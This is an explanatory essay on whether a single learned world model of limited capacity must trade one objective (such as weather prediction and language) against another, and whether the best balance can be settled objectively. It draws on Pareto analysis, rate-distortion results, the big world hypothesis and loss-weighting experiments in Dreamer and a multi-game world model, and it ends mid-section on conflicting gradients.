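# Trade-offs between objectives in a single learned world model, and whether they can be settled objectively

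## The argument and the two meanings of "exchange rate"

A world model is a learned system that predicts how its surroundings behave, including how they respond to actions. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and games, and researchers have extended the idea to medical imaging and finance. One model often has to predict several very different things. According to one argument, a model of limited size can gain in one domain only by losing in another, and when the domains differ in kind, there is no exchange rate to show which balance of gains and losses is best. Evidence for the first claim, which is about engineering, does little to support the second, which is about value.

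### Models, objectives and the frontier

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea back to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the modern version as a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a summary of the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The model, with learned parameters $\theta$, gives probabilities for the next situation, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_t$.

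The formula does not specify how much of the world the summary has to contain. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, while a video generator predicts whole images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of world models for robots, defines a world model by its function and allows it to predict pixels, objects, physical variables or rewards. The same model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. The survey cautions, for example, that realistic-looking video does not show that a model has captured the effects of a robot's actions.

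An *objective* is a quantity that developers train a model to do well on, or that users judge it by. *Capacity* is the limit on how much information a model can hold or use. The number of parameters, memory and computing time all affect it.

Four hypothetical models, all within the same capacity limit, each have a score out of 100 for weather prediction and another for language, such as how well the model predicts what people write.

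| Model | Weather prediction | Language |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 70 |
| R | 40 | 90 |
| S | 60 | 60 |

S is easy to rule out because Q beats it on both scores. One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so Q dominates S. None of the four dominates P, Q or R, so those three make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of available options that no other available option dominates. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) gives the formal definition for quantities to be minimised. For scores, where higher is better, a model $x^*$ is on the frontier if no available model $x$ has $f_i(x) \ge f_i(x^*)$ for every objective $i$ and $f_j(x) > f_j(x^*)$ for at least one objective $j$.

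Both the list of objectives and the set of available options matter. If S ran on a phone while Q needed a data centre, and the buyer cared about running costs, Q would no longer dominate S.

The remaining term, *opportunity cost*, comes from economics. It is the performance you give up on one objective to gain on another. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a worker called Karim earns €30 an hour and cares only about free time and spending money. An extra hour off costs him €30 of spending. With 18 hours off he could spend €180 a day, so if he spent only €70 he would give up €110 of spending without gaining any free time. S is wasteful in the same way, because replacing it with Q lowers neither score. Replacing P with Q has an opportunity cost of 20 points of weather prediction.

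### The argument in steps

1. A model has finite capacity.
2. Some objectives compete for that capacity.
3. So no model is best at all of them.
4. The domains differ in kind and share no unit.
5. So no fact independent of the chooser says which compromise is best.

Published versions of the argument tend to be about intelligence in general. Kevin Kelly draws on the engineering maxim "You can only have tradeoffs" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) hold in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any way of weighting goals and environments to form a single scale would be arbitrary.

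Steps 1 to 3 are valid on their own. Let $f_1$ be the weather score and $f_2$ the language score. Among models that fit within the given capacity, if the two objectives compete for that capacity, the models with the highest attainable $f_1$ fall short of the highest attainable $f_2$. No model therefore reaches both maxima, which is step 3. The two scores don't need a common unit, because the derivation never compares a weather score with a language score.

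The argument needs step 2 because finite capacity alone would not give the conclusion. Two tasks might draw on the same knowledge, or the model might have more than enough capacity for both.

Step 3 does not depend on step 4. Suppose a model forecasts temperatures in Norway and in Kenya, with errors in degrees Celsius for both, and has too little capacity to do each as well as a specialist model would. Step 4 is false here because the errors share a unit, but step 3 is still true. Textbook wording can obscure this difference. Miettinen and colleagues assume objectives that are "at least partly conflicting and possibly incommensurable", and say that this means no single solution optimises them all, though the conflict alone is enough to imply that.

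Step 4 matters only for step 5, and the inference from step 4 to step 5 is weaker than it looks. "Share no unit" could mean that the two domains have no common unit of *measurement*. That is true of weather and language, but also of Karim's hours and euros, and Karim has no special difficulty deciding how long to work. A common unit of measurement would not settle much either, because somebody would still have to say whether a degree of error in Kenya matters as much as a degree of error in Norway. "Share no unit" could also mean that the domains have no common measure of *value*. This claim does support step 5, but it comes close to assuming it, so a defender of the argument needs to give a separate reason for believing the claim.

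*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes a related point with bundles of fruit. Apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a consumer may prefer a bundle of three apples and four oranges to one of five apples and two oranges. Wang applies the term "incommensurable" to options rather than objectives. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose we add a fifth model, T, to the four-model example, with a score of 89 on both tasks. T does not dominate P, because P is one point better at weather. But almost anyone who cares about both tasks would choose T over P, since it gains 49 points in language and loses only one in weather, even though weather and language still differ in kind. So if step 5 holds, it holds for some pairs of models on the frontier and perhaps not for others, and the difference in kind between the domains does not tell us which.

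### Two exchange rates

People use "exchange rate" for two things in this argument, and step 5 concerns only one of them.

The *technical exchange rate* is how much of one objective a developer must give up to gain a unit of another. Between P and Q, the developer gives up 20 points of weather for 30 of language, or two thirds of a weather point per language point. Between Q and R, the rate is 30 for 20, or one and a half. Economists call this the marginal rate of transformation, and it often changes along the frontier. CORE Econ gives the example of Marina, a writer who becomes less productive the longer she works. Free time costs her about $43 of income an hour when she works two hours a day, but only about $19 when she works eight.

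Researchers can find a technical rate by building models and scoring them. The result describes only the models that somebody has built, and a better training method could move the whole frontier outwards. Miettinen and colleagues add that the true frontier may remain unknown when an objective only approximates an unknown function. Most test scores are approximations of this kind. Both limits are ordinary measurement uncertainties, and more data would reduce them.

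The *value exchange rate* is how much of one objective is *worth* giving up for a unit of another. That 20 points of weather buy 30 points of language does not say whether the purchase is a good one. To see what is missing, suppose that one point of language is worth $v$ points of weather, and that this rate is the same at every level of the scores. The models then have these totals, in weather points:

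- P: $90 + 40v$
- Q: $70 + 70v$
- R: $40 + 90v$
- S: $60 + 60v$

P is best if $v$ is below two thirds, R if $v$ is above one and a half, and Q if $v$ is in between. S is never best for any positive $v$. The two thresholds are the technical rates from P to Q and from Q to R. We can therefore work out from the scores which model is best for a given $v$, but not what $v$ is.

Economists call a value exchange rate like $v$ the marginal rate of substitution, and CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* defines it as the trade-off that a *person* is willing to make between two goods. Defined this way, it is an empirical quantity, and one could estimate Karim's by watching what he does when his wage changes. A national weather service might have a $v$ of 0.3 and a translation company a $v$ of 4, in which case the service should take P and the company R, and neither would be making a mistake. Someone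 who accepts step 5 can agree with all of this while denying that any single value of $v$ is correct no matter who is choosing.

Analysts kept the two rates apart when they studied how to allocate donor livers in the United States. An allocation policy has to set how far a liver may travel to reach a patient. Wider sharing evens out access between regions, but it lengthens transport and raises the risk of damage to the organ. As Wang recounts, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies on historical registry data and recorded total deaths, regional variation in access, transport distance and the spread of transplants across levels of severity. They could then show which policies were dominated and how much of one outcome each remaining policy gave up for another. They left the choice among the remaining policies to the policy community.

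Self-driving cars are a less clear case. Their planning software commonly adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the trajectory with the best score. According to Wang, engineers set these weights through test scenarios so that the planner behaves reliably, and no one claims that they express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. The use of such weights is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone has worked out a value exchange rate, even though the weights look like one.

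### What "objectively" could mean

In step 5, the phrase "independent of the chooser" has at least three possible readings. In everyday cases, it is easy to distinguish what depends on a point of view from what doesn't. In an example from the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta, the salt is to the right of the pepper from one side of the dinner table and to the left of it from the other, while a square is square from any point of view. It is harder to say what a trade-off would have to be independent of.

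In one sense, "objective" means independent of anyone's aims, and the technical exchange rate is objective in this sense. According to The New York Review of Books, Robert Nozick listed three marks of an objective fact: observers can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds whatever people believe or desire. Two laboratories that score P and Q on the same tests should find the same 20-for-30 trade, whatever result they prefer.

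The case for an objective value exchange rate is much weaker. Spohn argues in *On the Objectivity of Facts, Beliefs, and Values* that a thing can be red in a world without perceivers, but that nothing can be valuable in a world without valuers, such as one that contains only stars and stones. Philosophers who believe that values exist independently of minds would disagree. But if Spohn is right, step 5 is true on this reading for a reason unrelated to steps 1 to 4. The difference between weather and language then adds nothing to the argument, because step 5 would be just as true of a model whose only objective was to forecast the weather. No fact independent of all valuers would make accurate forecasts worth having.

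"Objective" may also mean independent of the units used. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) counts a numerical claim as empirically meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every change of scale that the type of measurement allows. In his example, the claim that the sun's mass is greater than $10^6$ is neither true nor false until someone names a unit, while the claim that its mass is at least ten times the earth's is true in any unit.

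Adding up the two scores fails this test. The totals are 130 for P, 140 for Q, 130 for R and 120 for S, so Q wins. Marking the weather test out of 200 instead doubles every weather score without changing the models. The totals become 220, 210, 170 and 180, so P wins. Domination is more robust, because Q beats S on both tests under any rescaling that keeps each test's scores in the same order.

A rule can pass the test for units and still depend on someone's aims. If the two scores are multiplied, Q wins with 4,900 against 3,600 for each of the others. Doubling every weather score leaves that order unchanged, although moving the zero point by adding 100 to every weather score puts R first. The multiplication rule favours balanced models over lopsided ones, and a weather service has no reason to want balance.

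The weakest reading requires only that all reasonable choosers agree. Spohn thinks this is the only sense in which values could be objective. He means the agreement people would reach with all possible experience and perfect powers of reasoning, not majority opinion, since a million people can be wrong as easily as one. He also thinks there are stronger reasons to restrict claims to objectivity for values than for beliefs.

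On this reading, step 5 makes a substantial claim that could be false for some pairs of models. Reasonable people who care about both tasks would probably all prefer T to P. It is much harder to believe that they would all come to prefer Q to P, or agree on any particular $v$, however long they reasoned. Even the agreement about T depends on who takes part. A forecaster with no use for language would keep P for its one extra point, and it would be odd to call that unreasonable.

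## Why a model of limited capacity must trade one task against another

Step 2 of the argument, that some objectives compete for a model's capacity, is true of only some sets of tasks. Very small examples are enough to show this.

### Rewards on a line

*Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that can move left or right along a row of squares. In one version of the task, two rewards lie to its right. The agent collects both by always moving right, so it never needs to track its position or which rewards it has collected.

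In the other version there is a reward at each end. To collect both, the agent has to go one way and then turn round, so its action has to depend on its situation. Switching between two actions takes 1 bit of information. An agent with less than that can only repeat a single action, so it has to pick one reward and give up the other.

Both versions have two rewards, and the researchers set the distances so that movement costs are equal. The same limited agent faces a trade-off only in the version where the action that serves one goal does not also serve the other.

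A shortage of capacity can also hurt performance without causing a trade-off. An agent that can hold only two symbols in memory will miss the repeating pattern in AABAAB, which requires remembering three. If spotting that pattern is its only goal, it does badly without sacrificing one goal for another.

### Measuring the shortage in bits

To generalize this, Turner and colleagues use *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, such as saving a photograph as a smaller file with less detail. The *rate* is the amount of information kept, in bits, and the *distortion* is the resulting error. The theory gives the smallest average distortion that any compression scheme can reach at a given rate.

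Here the thing to compress is the agent's situation. The researchers begin with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the rule for choosing actions that an agent with no capacity limit would follow. The limited agent doesn't see the true state $s$. It sees a compressed version $\tilde s$, which an encoding $\phi$ produces from $s$, and it has to choose its action from that. The distortion is the difference between what the optimal policy would do in $s$ and what the limited agent does on seeing $\tilde s$. With a capacity of $R$ bits, the lowest average distortion is

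$$D(R) = \inf_{\phi(\tilde S \mid S)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^*_S \,\|\, \pi^\phi_{\tilde S}\right) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(S;\tilde S) \le R$$

The mutual information $I(S;\tilde S)$ is the number of bits the compressed state preserves about the true state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The infimum, written $\inf$, picks out the best encoding within the limit.

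A one-move game illustrates the formula. A reward appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and a signal shows the agent which. With 1 bit, the agent can follow the signal every time, so $D(1) = 0$. With 0 bits, the compressed state is the same whatever the signal, so the closest the agent can come to the optimal policy is to move each way with probability 1/2, which gives $D(0) = 1$ bit.

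Turner and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the lowest rate at which the distortion is zero:

$$R^* = \inf\{R \ge 0 : D(R) = 0\}$$

The one-move game has an $R^*$ of 1 bit. If the reward always appeared on the right, $R^*$ would be 0. $R^*$ depends on the agent as well as its surroundings, because it changes with the actions the agent can take, the states it can detect and what counts as a reward. Chess has a high complexity because its many positions call for conflicting strategies, while a few patterns of play are enough for noughts and crosses.

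They also prove a bound on how much reward the limited agent loses:

$$V^*(\mu) - V^{\tilde\pi_\phi}(\mu) \le \frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the gap in expected total reward between the optimal policy and the best imitation of it at rate $R$, for starting states drawn from $\mu$. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice because errors build up when a wrong action both reduces reward immediately and takes the agent to states where the optimal policy would never have gone. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ in probability when their divergence is small.

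The bound is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it may seem, because it is only an upper limit on the loss. It guarantees that an agent with low distortion loses little, but an agent with high distortion can lose little too. For example, if the optimal policy turns left where turning right would be just as good, an agent that turns right there has some distortion but loses nothing.

The bound also quickly stops being informative as $D(R)$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the right-hand side is below 10 only when $D(R)$ is under 0.02 nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous at low rates and offer a second one, built on a different inequality. At the same $\gamma$, though, the second bound is below 10 only when $D(R)$ is under about 0.01 nats. Their results from small worlds, where they computed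 the best policies directly, are better evidence that scarce capacity hurts.

### Specialists and hedgers

These worlds are three-by-three grids. The agent starts in the centre and can move up, down, left or right. On each trial, a goal worth +1 appears in one of two outer squares, and the state includes a marker showing which one. Leaving aside rotations and reflections, there are six ways to place the pair, such as two opposite edges or a corner and the edge next to it. The researchers ran each arrangement with goal probabilities of .50 and .50, and again with .70 and .30. They then lowered $R$ and observed how the best policy changed.

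As its capacity ran low, the agent dropped one goal and concentrated on the other only when the other was easier or more rewarding to pursue. With a corner and an adjacent edge, the limited agent favoured the edge, which is closer, and favoured it more when the goal appeared there more often. When the two goals were equally easy to exploit, the agent hedged. With two opposite edges, it moved towards each with probability one half. With two opposite corners, the most complex arrangement, its policy approached a random walk as capacity ran low.

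Limiting capacity did not always reduce performance more on more complex tasks. The agent can handle opposite edges almost perfectly with about 1 bit, since it only needs to know whether to go up or down. Below that level its performance collapses. Adjacent corners require more information in total, but their routes share moves, so a severely limited agent does better with them than with opposite edges. Turner and colleagues conclude that the two most important properties of a pair of tasks are similarity, meaning that a move towards one goal also brings the agent closer to the other, and asymmetry, meaning that one goal gives more reward for the effort.

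The contrast between specialising and hedging depends partly on how Turner and colleagues measure error. In the one-move game with 0 bits, an agent that always moves right and an agent that tosses a coin both win half the time, so they are equally good judged by reward alone. But the divergence is infinite for an agent that never takes an action the optimal policy sometimes requires, so the coin-tosser is far better under this measure. Suppose instead that the reward appears on the right 70 per cent of the time. The 0-bit agent with the lowest distortion moves right 70 per cent of the time and wins 58 per cent of its games ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$), while an agent that always moved right would win 70 per cent. Turner and colleagues state that their measure describes an agent that tries to emulate the optimal policy. An agent that tried to earn as much reward as possible would sometimes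 specialise where theirs hedges.

Scarce capacity makes some compromise necessary, but it doesn't determine which one. That also depends on how often each goal comes up and how error is measured, and the researchers chose both. The goals don't differ in kind here, since each is worth +1 in the same unit. The grids therefore support steps 1 to 3 but not step 5, the claim about which compromise is best. Once somebody has fixed the frequencies and the measure of error, the best policy can be calculated.

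### From nine squares to a large network

The trade-off appears only when $R$ is below $R^*$. Nobody knows $R^*$ for a combination like "predict the weather and what people write", so these grids don't show that a large network that is good at language must be bad at weather. $R$ also doesn't correspond to a number that engineers can look up, such as a parameter count. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger!* that such a limit in bits is hard to measure or enforce except in problems simple enough to solve on paper.

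The calculation also leaves out training. Turner and colleagues start from a known optimal policy and compute the best possible compression of it. Developers of a real network have neither the optimal policy nor its best compression, and gradual training on examples may leave the network well short of what its size allows. Like S in the four-model example, such a network could improve on both scores before facing any trade-off. The grid agents also have a fixed capacity limit and can't move capacity between tasks as needed, as some software can.

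Animals with limited attention and memory may face similar trade-offs. A generalist that eats many foods has to process more kinds of cue than a specialist, so it should make more mistakes on any one food. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) reports that a number of studies, mainly of insects, support this prediction, but that the evidence is mixed. According to theoretical models, specialists may evolve only under particular conditions, such as when wrong decisions do little harm. The paper also cites a study in which London taxi drivers, who have to learn the layout of the whole city, were worse at learning new spatial information than bus drivers, who follow set routes.

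A real trade-off may not show up in the data. For any one person, answering faster usually means making more errors. But some people process information much faster than others and can be both quicker and more accurate than average. Speed and accuracy may then rise together across a group, even though each person still has to give up one to gain the other. Del Giudice and Crespi take this point from evolutionary biology, where differences in how much food animals get can hide the trade-off between growing and producing offspring.

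A large neural network can beat a small one at both weather and language tasks even if neither network could improve at one without getting worse at the other. To test for this trade-off, researchers have to hold a network's capacity fixed and change only how the network divides it between the tasks.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

People who think intelligence must involve trade-offs often appeal to a much broader result. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over every possible problem, all search algorithms perform equally well. Let $f$ be a function that assigns a value to each of a finite set of options, and let $d_m$ be the values that an algorithm has found after trying $m$ different options. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

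$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The sum gives every possible function the same weight, so an algorithm that does better than another on some functions must do worse than it on others.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight arrangements, all equally likely. Opening the boxes in the order A, B, C finds a prize on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the one where all the boxes are empty. Every other order gives the same counts. Looking in A before choosing the next box doesn't help either, because the contents of A carry no information about B or C.

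Now suppose that C is always empty, which leaves four arrangements. The order A, B, C finds a prize on the first try in two of them and on the second try in one. The order C, A, B takes one try longer in each of those three cases, and both orders fail when all the boxes are empty. The first order now dominates the second, so a searcher can choose it without doing worse in any arrangement.

Turner and colleagues note that the theorem assumes every task is equally likely, which isn't true in the real world because nature has structure. The assumption is especially unsuitable for world models. If all possible worlds were equally likely, past observations would carry no information about anything the model had not yet observed, just as box A carried none about box B. No model could then forecast tomorrow's weather better than chance, so the assumption fails in any world where a model reliably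 does.

The theorem also holds for a searcher with unlimited memory and computing power, so it can't explain why a finite model would face a trade-off that a bigger one could avoid.

An essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, concedes that such proofs depend on their assumptions and defends a looser "No Free Lunch principle" instead. It compares a mind that is best at everything to an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. The organism would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. The essay argues that we can define such an organism or such a mind, but nobody could build either. A generalist that did fairly well everywhere would lose to specialists in each field.

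A reader replied below the essay that none of this stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge range of problems. There may be a limit beyond which every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but humans could be a long way from it. In Pareto terms, one option can dominate another even if no option is best at everything. The essay's author later added that individual AI systems now did well across many tasks without the switching between separate modules that the essay describes, but still rejected superintelligence. The organism example makes it plausible that nothing is best everywhere, as step 3 claims, but it doesn't show how large the sacrifices must be.

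### A world bigger than the agent

Even if capacity keeps rising, $R$ may never pass $R^*$ for many problems, which would answer the objection to step 2 that models will outgrow the trade-off. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, have proposed a reason, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, summarised it for a talk by Javed. The hypothesis is that the world is often several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy, or the value function that gives the future reward to expect from each situation.

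One argument for the hypothesis is that agents are part of the world they model. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that to model the world in every detail, an agent would also have to model itself in every detail. That self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

Lewandowski and colleagues formalised this idea. Earlier researchers had limited the agent by hand, for example by capping its storage, computing or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that such caps can be arbitrary and get in the way of scaling up, so they describe the environment as an unlimited computation in which the same local rule applies everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its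 eight neighbours. Such a grid can run any program, so a finite patch of it can be an agent with inputs, outputs and a memory. They use the example to show that an agent of any finite size is smaller than the world that contains it, not to suggest building agents this way.

They also prove that agents of every size face a kind of trade-off. An agent scores higher on their measure of success, *interactivity*, when its behaviour keeps getting more complex but remains predictable from its past experience. The agent can use its capacity to behave in more complex ways or to predict its behaviour better, and its total capacity limits its interactivity. This trade-off is between two parts of one measure, not between two domains such as weather and language.

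If the hypothesis is right, an agent can keep learning instead of settling on one fixed compromise, an option the grid agents lacked. It can then keep its approximation good for whatever it is facing now. This is usually called *tracking*. An agent without room for both weather and language could be good at weather this month and at language next month, but it would have to forget some of what it knew about weather to make room for language. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) splits the long-run error of a limited agent into two parts, which resemble the loss of old knowledge and the loss of the ability to learn new things.

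The same work proposes that a simulated big world should offer no diminishing returns to capacity. This is a specification for a test environment, not a finding about the real world. Step 2 would follow if the real world were like that and knowledge of weather had nothing in common with knowledge of language, because any capacity used for one could have reduced errors on the other. But the second condition is a separate assumption, since two domains in a very big world can still share structure, as the two adjacent corners did. Some tasks are also small. Once a model plays noughts and crosses perfectly, extra capacity for that game can't improve its play.

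The big world hypothesis is therefore good support for step 1 and for the view that many models will stay below $R^*$. It does not settle whether two particular domains compete.

### Conflicts that more capacity would not remove

Tasks can also interfere with each other when a model has plenty of capacity. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, describe a neural network that has learned to name the colour in which a word appears and to read the word aloud. It then learns a third task, responding to the word by hand. It learns this task fastest by reusing the internal representation of words that it already uses for reading aloud.

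Responding by hand interferes with naming the colour, even though the two tasks have no part of the network in common. Responding by hand activates the representation of the word, which also starts the response of reading it aloud, and that response interferes with naming the colour. The network could avoid this by forming a separate representation of words, but it would then learn more slowly. According to Musslick and Cohen, even modest sharing of representations between tasks can sharply reduce the number of tasks a network can do at once, and similar interference can limit working memory in a model with no limit on its number of units.

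They think this is worth accepting in many cases, since shared representations let a network learn faster and generalise better. The trade-off is between learning quickly and doing several things at once. A system that can do its tasks one at a time avoids most of the problem. A world model can often do that, but not when it has to predict several aspects of the same scene together, such as where a speaker will walk and what they will say.

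Missing information also causes conflicts. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military systems that identify aircraft from pictures. One matches every picture to a fixed list of aircraft. The other can add to its list, so it can discover an experimental aircraft, but it also has to distinguish new aircraft from old ones seen from an odd angle. A larger memory won't help if the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. Adjusting the system to detect more new aircraft will also make it mistake more old aircraft for new ones.

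Limited data has a related effect, which statisticians call the *bias–variance trade-off*. A simple statistical model misses real patterns, while a complex one can fit the noise in its sample and change greatly from one sample to the next. In this classic account, adding parameters without adding data can make predictions worse.

Richard Levins made the best-known claim of this kind about scientific models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once, so a biologist must sacrifice one for the other two. Some fisheries biologists gave up generality and made exact forecasts for particular cases. Others, trained in physics, gave up realism and wrote exact equations for idealised populations. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

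His reasons were largely practical. A model that included everything would have too many parameters to measure, equations nobody could solve, and results nobody could interpret. Computers have since made the equations much less of an obstacle, but faster computers don't supply missing measurements or make results easier to interpret.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the three aims don't logically have to conflict. Two models of population growth illustrate this. In the exponential model, $dN/dt = rN$, a population of size $N$ grows without limit at rate $r$. The logistic model, $dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K)$, adds crowding, with $K$ as the largest population that the habitat can support. The logistic model is more realistic, and it is also more general because it turns into the exponential model when $K$ is very large. Once someone supplies the numbers, its forecasts are just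 as exact. The objection counts against any claim that the three aims must always conflict, but less against Levins's practical worry, since anyone using the logistic model has to measure $K$ as well as $r$.

Part of the disagreement is about what "trade-off" means, and John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg separated three senses of it in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009):

- In a *strict* trade-off, raising one quality always lowers the other.
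- In an *increase* trade-off, the two cannot rise together, though one may rise while the other stays where it is.
- In a *Levins* trade-off, the two cannot both be at their maximum.

The four models of weather and language fit only the last description. Moving from S to Q raises both scores, so across all four there is neither a strict trade-off nor an increase trade-off. But P has the highest weather score, R has the highest language score, and no model has both. Step 3 is only a claim of this last kind. Among P, Q and R alone, the trade-off is strict, so developers have to give up some of one score to improve the other only if they have already reached the frontier.

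Matthewson and Weisberg applied these distinctions to precision and generality, where logic does impose some limits. Narrowing a description's range of values can rule out cases it used to fit but can never add new ones. "The average temperature in January is between −10 and 0 °C" is true of Oslo but not of Nairobi. Widening the range to between −10 and 25 °C makes the statement true of both cities but much less useful in either.

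A learned model can get around this limit by taking the city as an input and giving a narrow range for each one. It then has to store more than one range, so being both precise and general requires more capacity. The extra capacity needed depends on how much the weather in the two cities has in common.

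## Whether objectives compete in trained networks, and what scale changes

A robot's world model often predicts both what the camera will see next and the reward, a number that measures how well the robot's task is going. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied how these objectives compete in Dreamer, a family of world models. Dreamer compresses each camera image into a short summary. One part of the model reconstructs the image from that summary and another predicts the reward from it, so both depend on what the summary keeps.

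### Pictures and rewards in one network

Training adjusts the network to make a single number small. That number is a weighted sum of errors, which engineers call *losses*:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_o\mathcal{L}_o + w_r\mathcal{L}_r + w_d\mathcal{L}_d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the error in the redrawn image and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the error in the predicted reward. The loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ measures how much the model's forecast of its next summary differs from the summary it forms once the next image arrives. Developers usually set all three weights to about 1.

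Equal weights favour the image loss because it adds up an error for every colour value of every pixel. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 such values, while the reward is one number. Ma and colleagues found that the image loss was about a hundred times as large as the reward loss, so training mostly improved the picture.

One of their tests had a robot arm pull up a lever. They trained several models on the same recorded experience and varied only the loss weights. With a reward weight of $w_r = 1$, the model wrongly linked the movement of the arm to the movement of the lever. It predicted the wrong rewards, and the agent failed to lift the lever. With $w_r = 100$, the model did not make this mistake. In a further test, the true state of the scene was easier to recover from the summaries of models with a higher reward weight.

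Removing the image loss altogether made the agents learn less, and their results varied a lot from run to run, because rewards alone carry too little information to learn from. So predicting images helps the model predict rewards up to a point, then starts to interfere. Ma and colleagues attribute the interference partly to limited capacity. But comparing loss weights in a network of fixed size can't show whether a larger network could have predicted both well.

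To avoid searching for good weights by hand, they let the network learn them. Each loss gets its own adjustable number $\sigma_i$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \log \sigma_i\right)$$

For a given loss, the best choice is $\sigma_i = \mathcal{L}_i$, so every loss equals 1 after scaling. Substituting this into the formula gives the sum of the logarithms of the losses, plus a constant. Measuring one loss in units half the size then only adds another constant, so the same model stays best, whereas changing units could change which model was best when raw weather and language scores were added.

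However, a reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, and weights that large can make training unstable. Ma and colleagues therefore replace $\log \sigma_i$ with $\log(1+\sigma_i)$. This lowers the weight on a loss of 0.01 to about 9.5, while an image loss of 1 gets a weight of about 0.6. After scaling, the image loss is still larger than the reward loss, but by a factor of about 6.5 instead of 100. The balance between the losses therefore depends partly on their units again.

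With these weights, success rates or total rewards on the robot tasks rose by 10 to 69 per cent in absolute terms. The original agent learned nothing useful on two hard tasks, while the new one succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time at pushing an object and more than 90 per cent of the time at assembling parts. The new weights made little difference on tests with clean images and large, obvious targets. This fits the explanation, since those images contain little irrelevant detail to crowd out the reward.

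The robot's owner can work out a value exchange rate between accurate pictures and accurate reward predictions, even though they differ in kind, because the owner wants both only as a means of getting the lever lifted. The owner can try several weights and count the lifts. Weather and language share no such goal unless a user supplies one.

### One model for 26 games

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, tried to fit 26 Atari video games, which look different and follow different rules, into one world model. They started with STORM, a world model designed for one game at a time, and added a label identifying the game. It failed to learn effectively when trained on all the games together. Even with several separate image encoders, which compress the images, it performed worse than the researchers' own design.

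Their design divides the model into modules. Groups of similar games share an image encoder. A small routing network picks a few "experts" for each game from a common pool, and each expert is a network that predicts how a game unfolds. The experts' outputs then pass through another network that all the games share. The researchers also used the HarmonyDream weights to stop any one game from dominating training.

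This single agent averaged 110.4 per cent of a human player's score, 3.8 percentage points below the 114.2 per cent averaged by 26 separate STORM models, each trained on one game. The modular model took up 972.5 megabytes, about half the 1,977.5 megabytes that the separate models took up together.

The modular model is nearly 13 times the size of one STORM model, so it handles 26 games with just under half the total size of 26 separate models. The games may share a good deal of structure, or the separate models may have had spare capacity. The comparison doesn't show that a network can take on 25 more games without getting larger.

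It is also unclear why the plain shared model failed. Adding experts improved the scores more than adding image encoders did, but each extra expert adds parameters and also lets the model handle different games in different parts of the network. Either effect could explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also report a 74.5 per cent success rate across 50 robot tasks. This is hard to compare with the 72.9 per cent of an earlier system, because their agent had 500 steps to complete each task and the earlier system had only 150. The earlier system also had far more practice and received exact measurements instead of images.

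### When training pulls in two directions

Engineers often blame conflicting *gradients* when tasks interfere. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when they point in partly opposite directions, so a training step based on one task's gradient raises the other task's loss.

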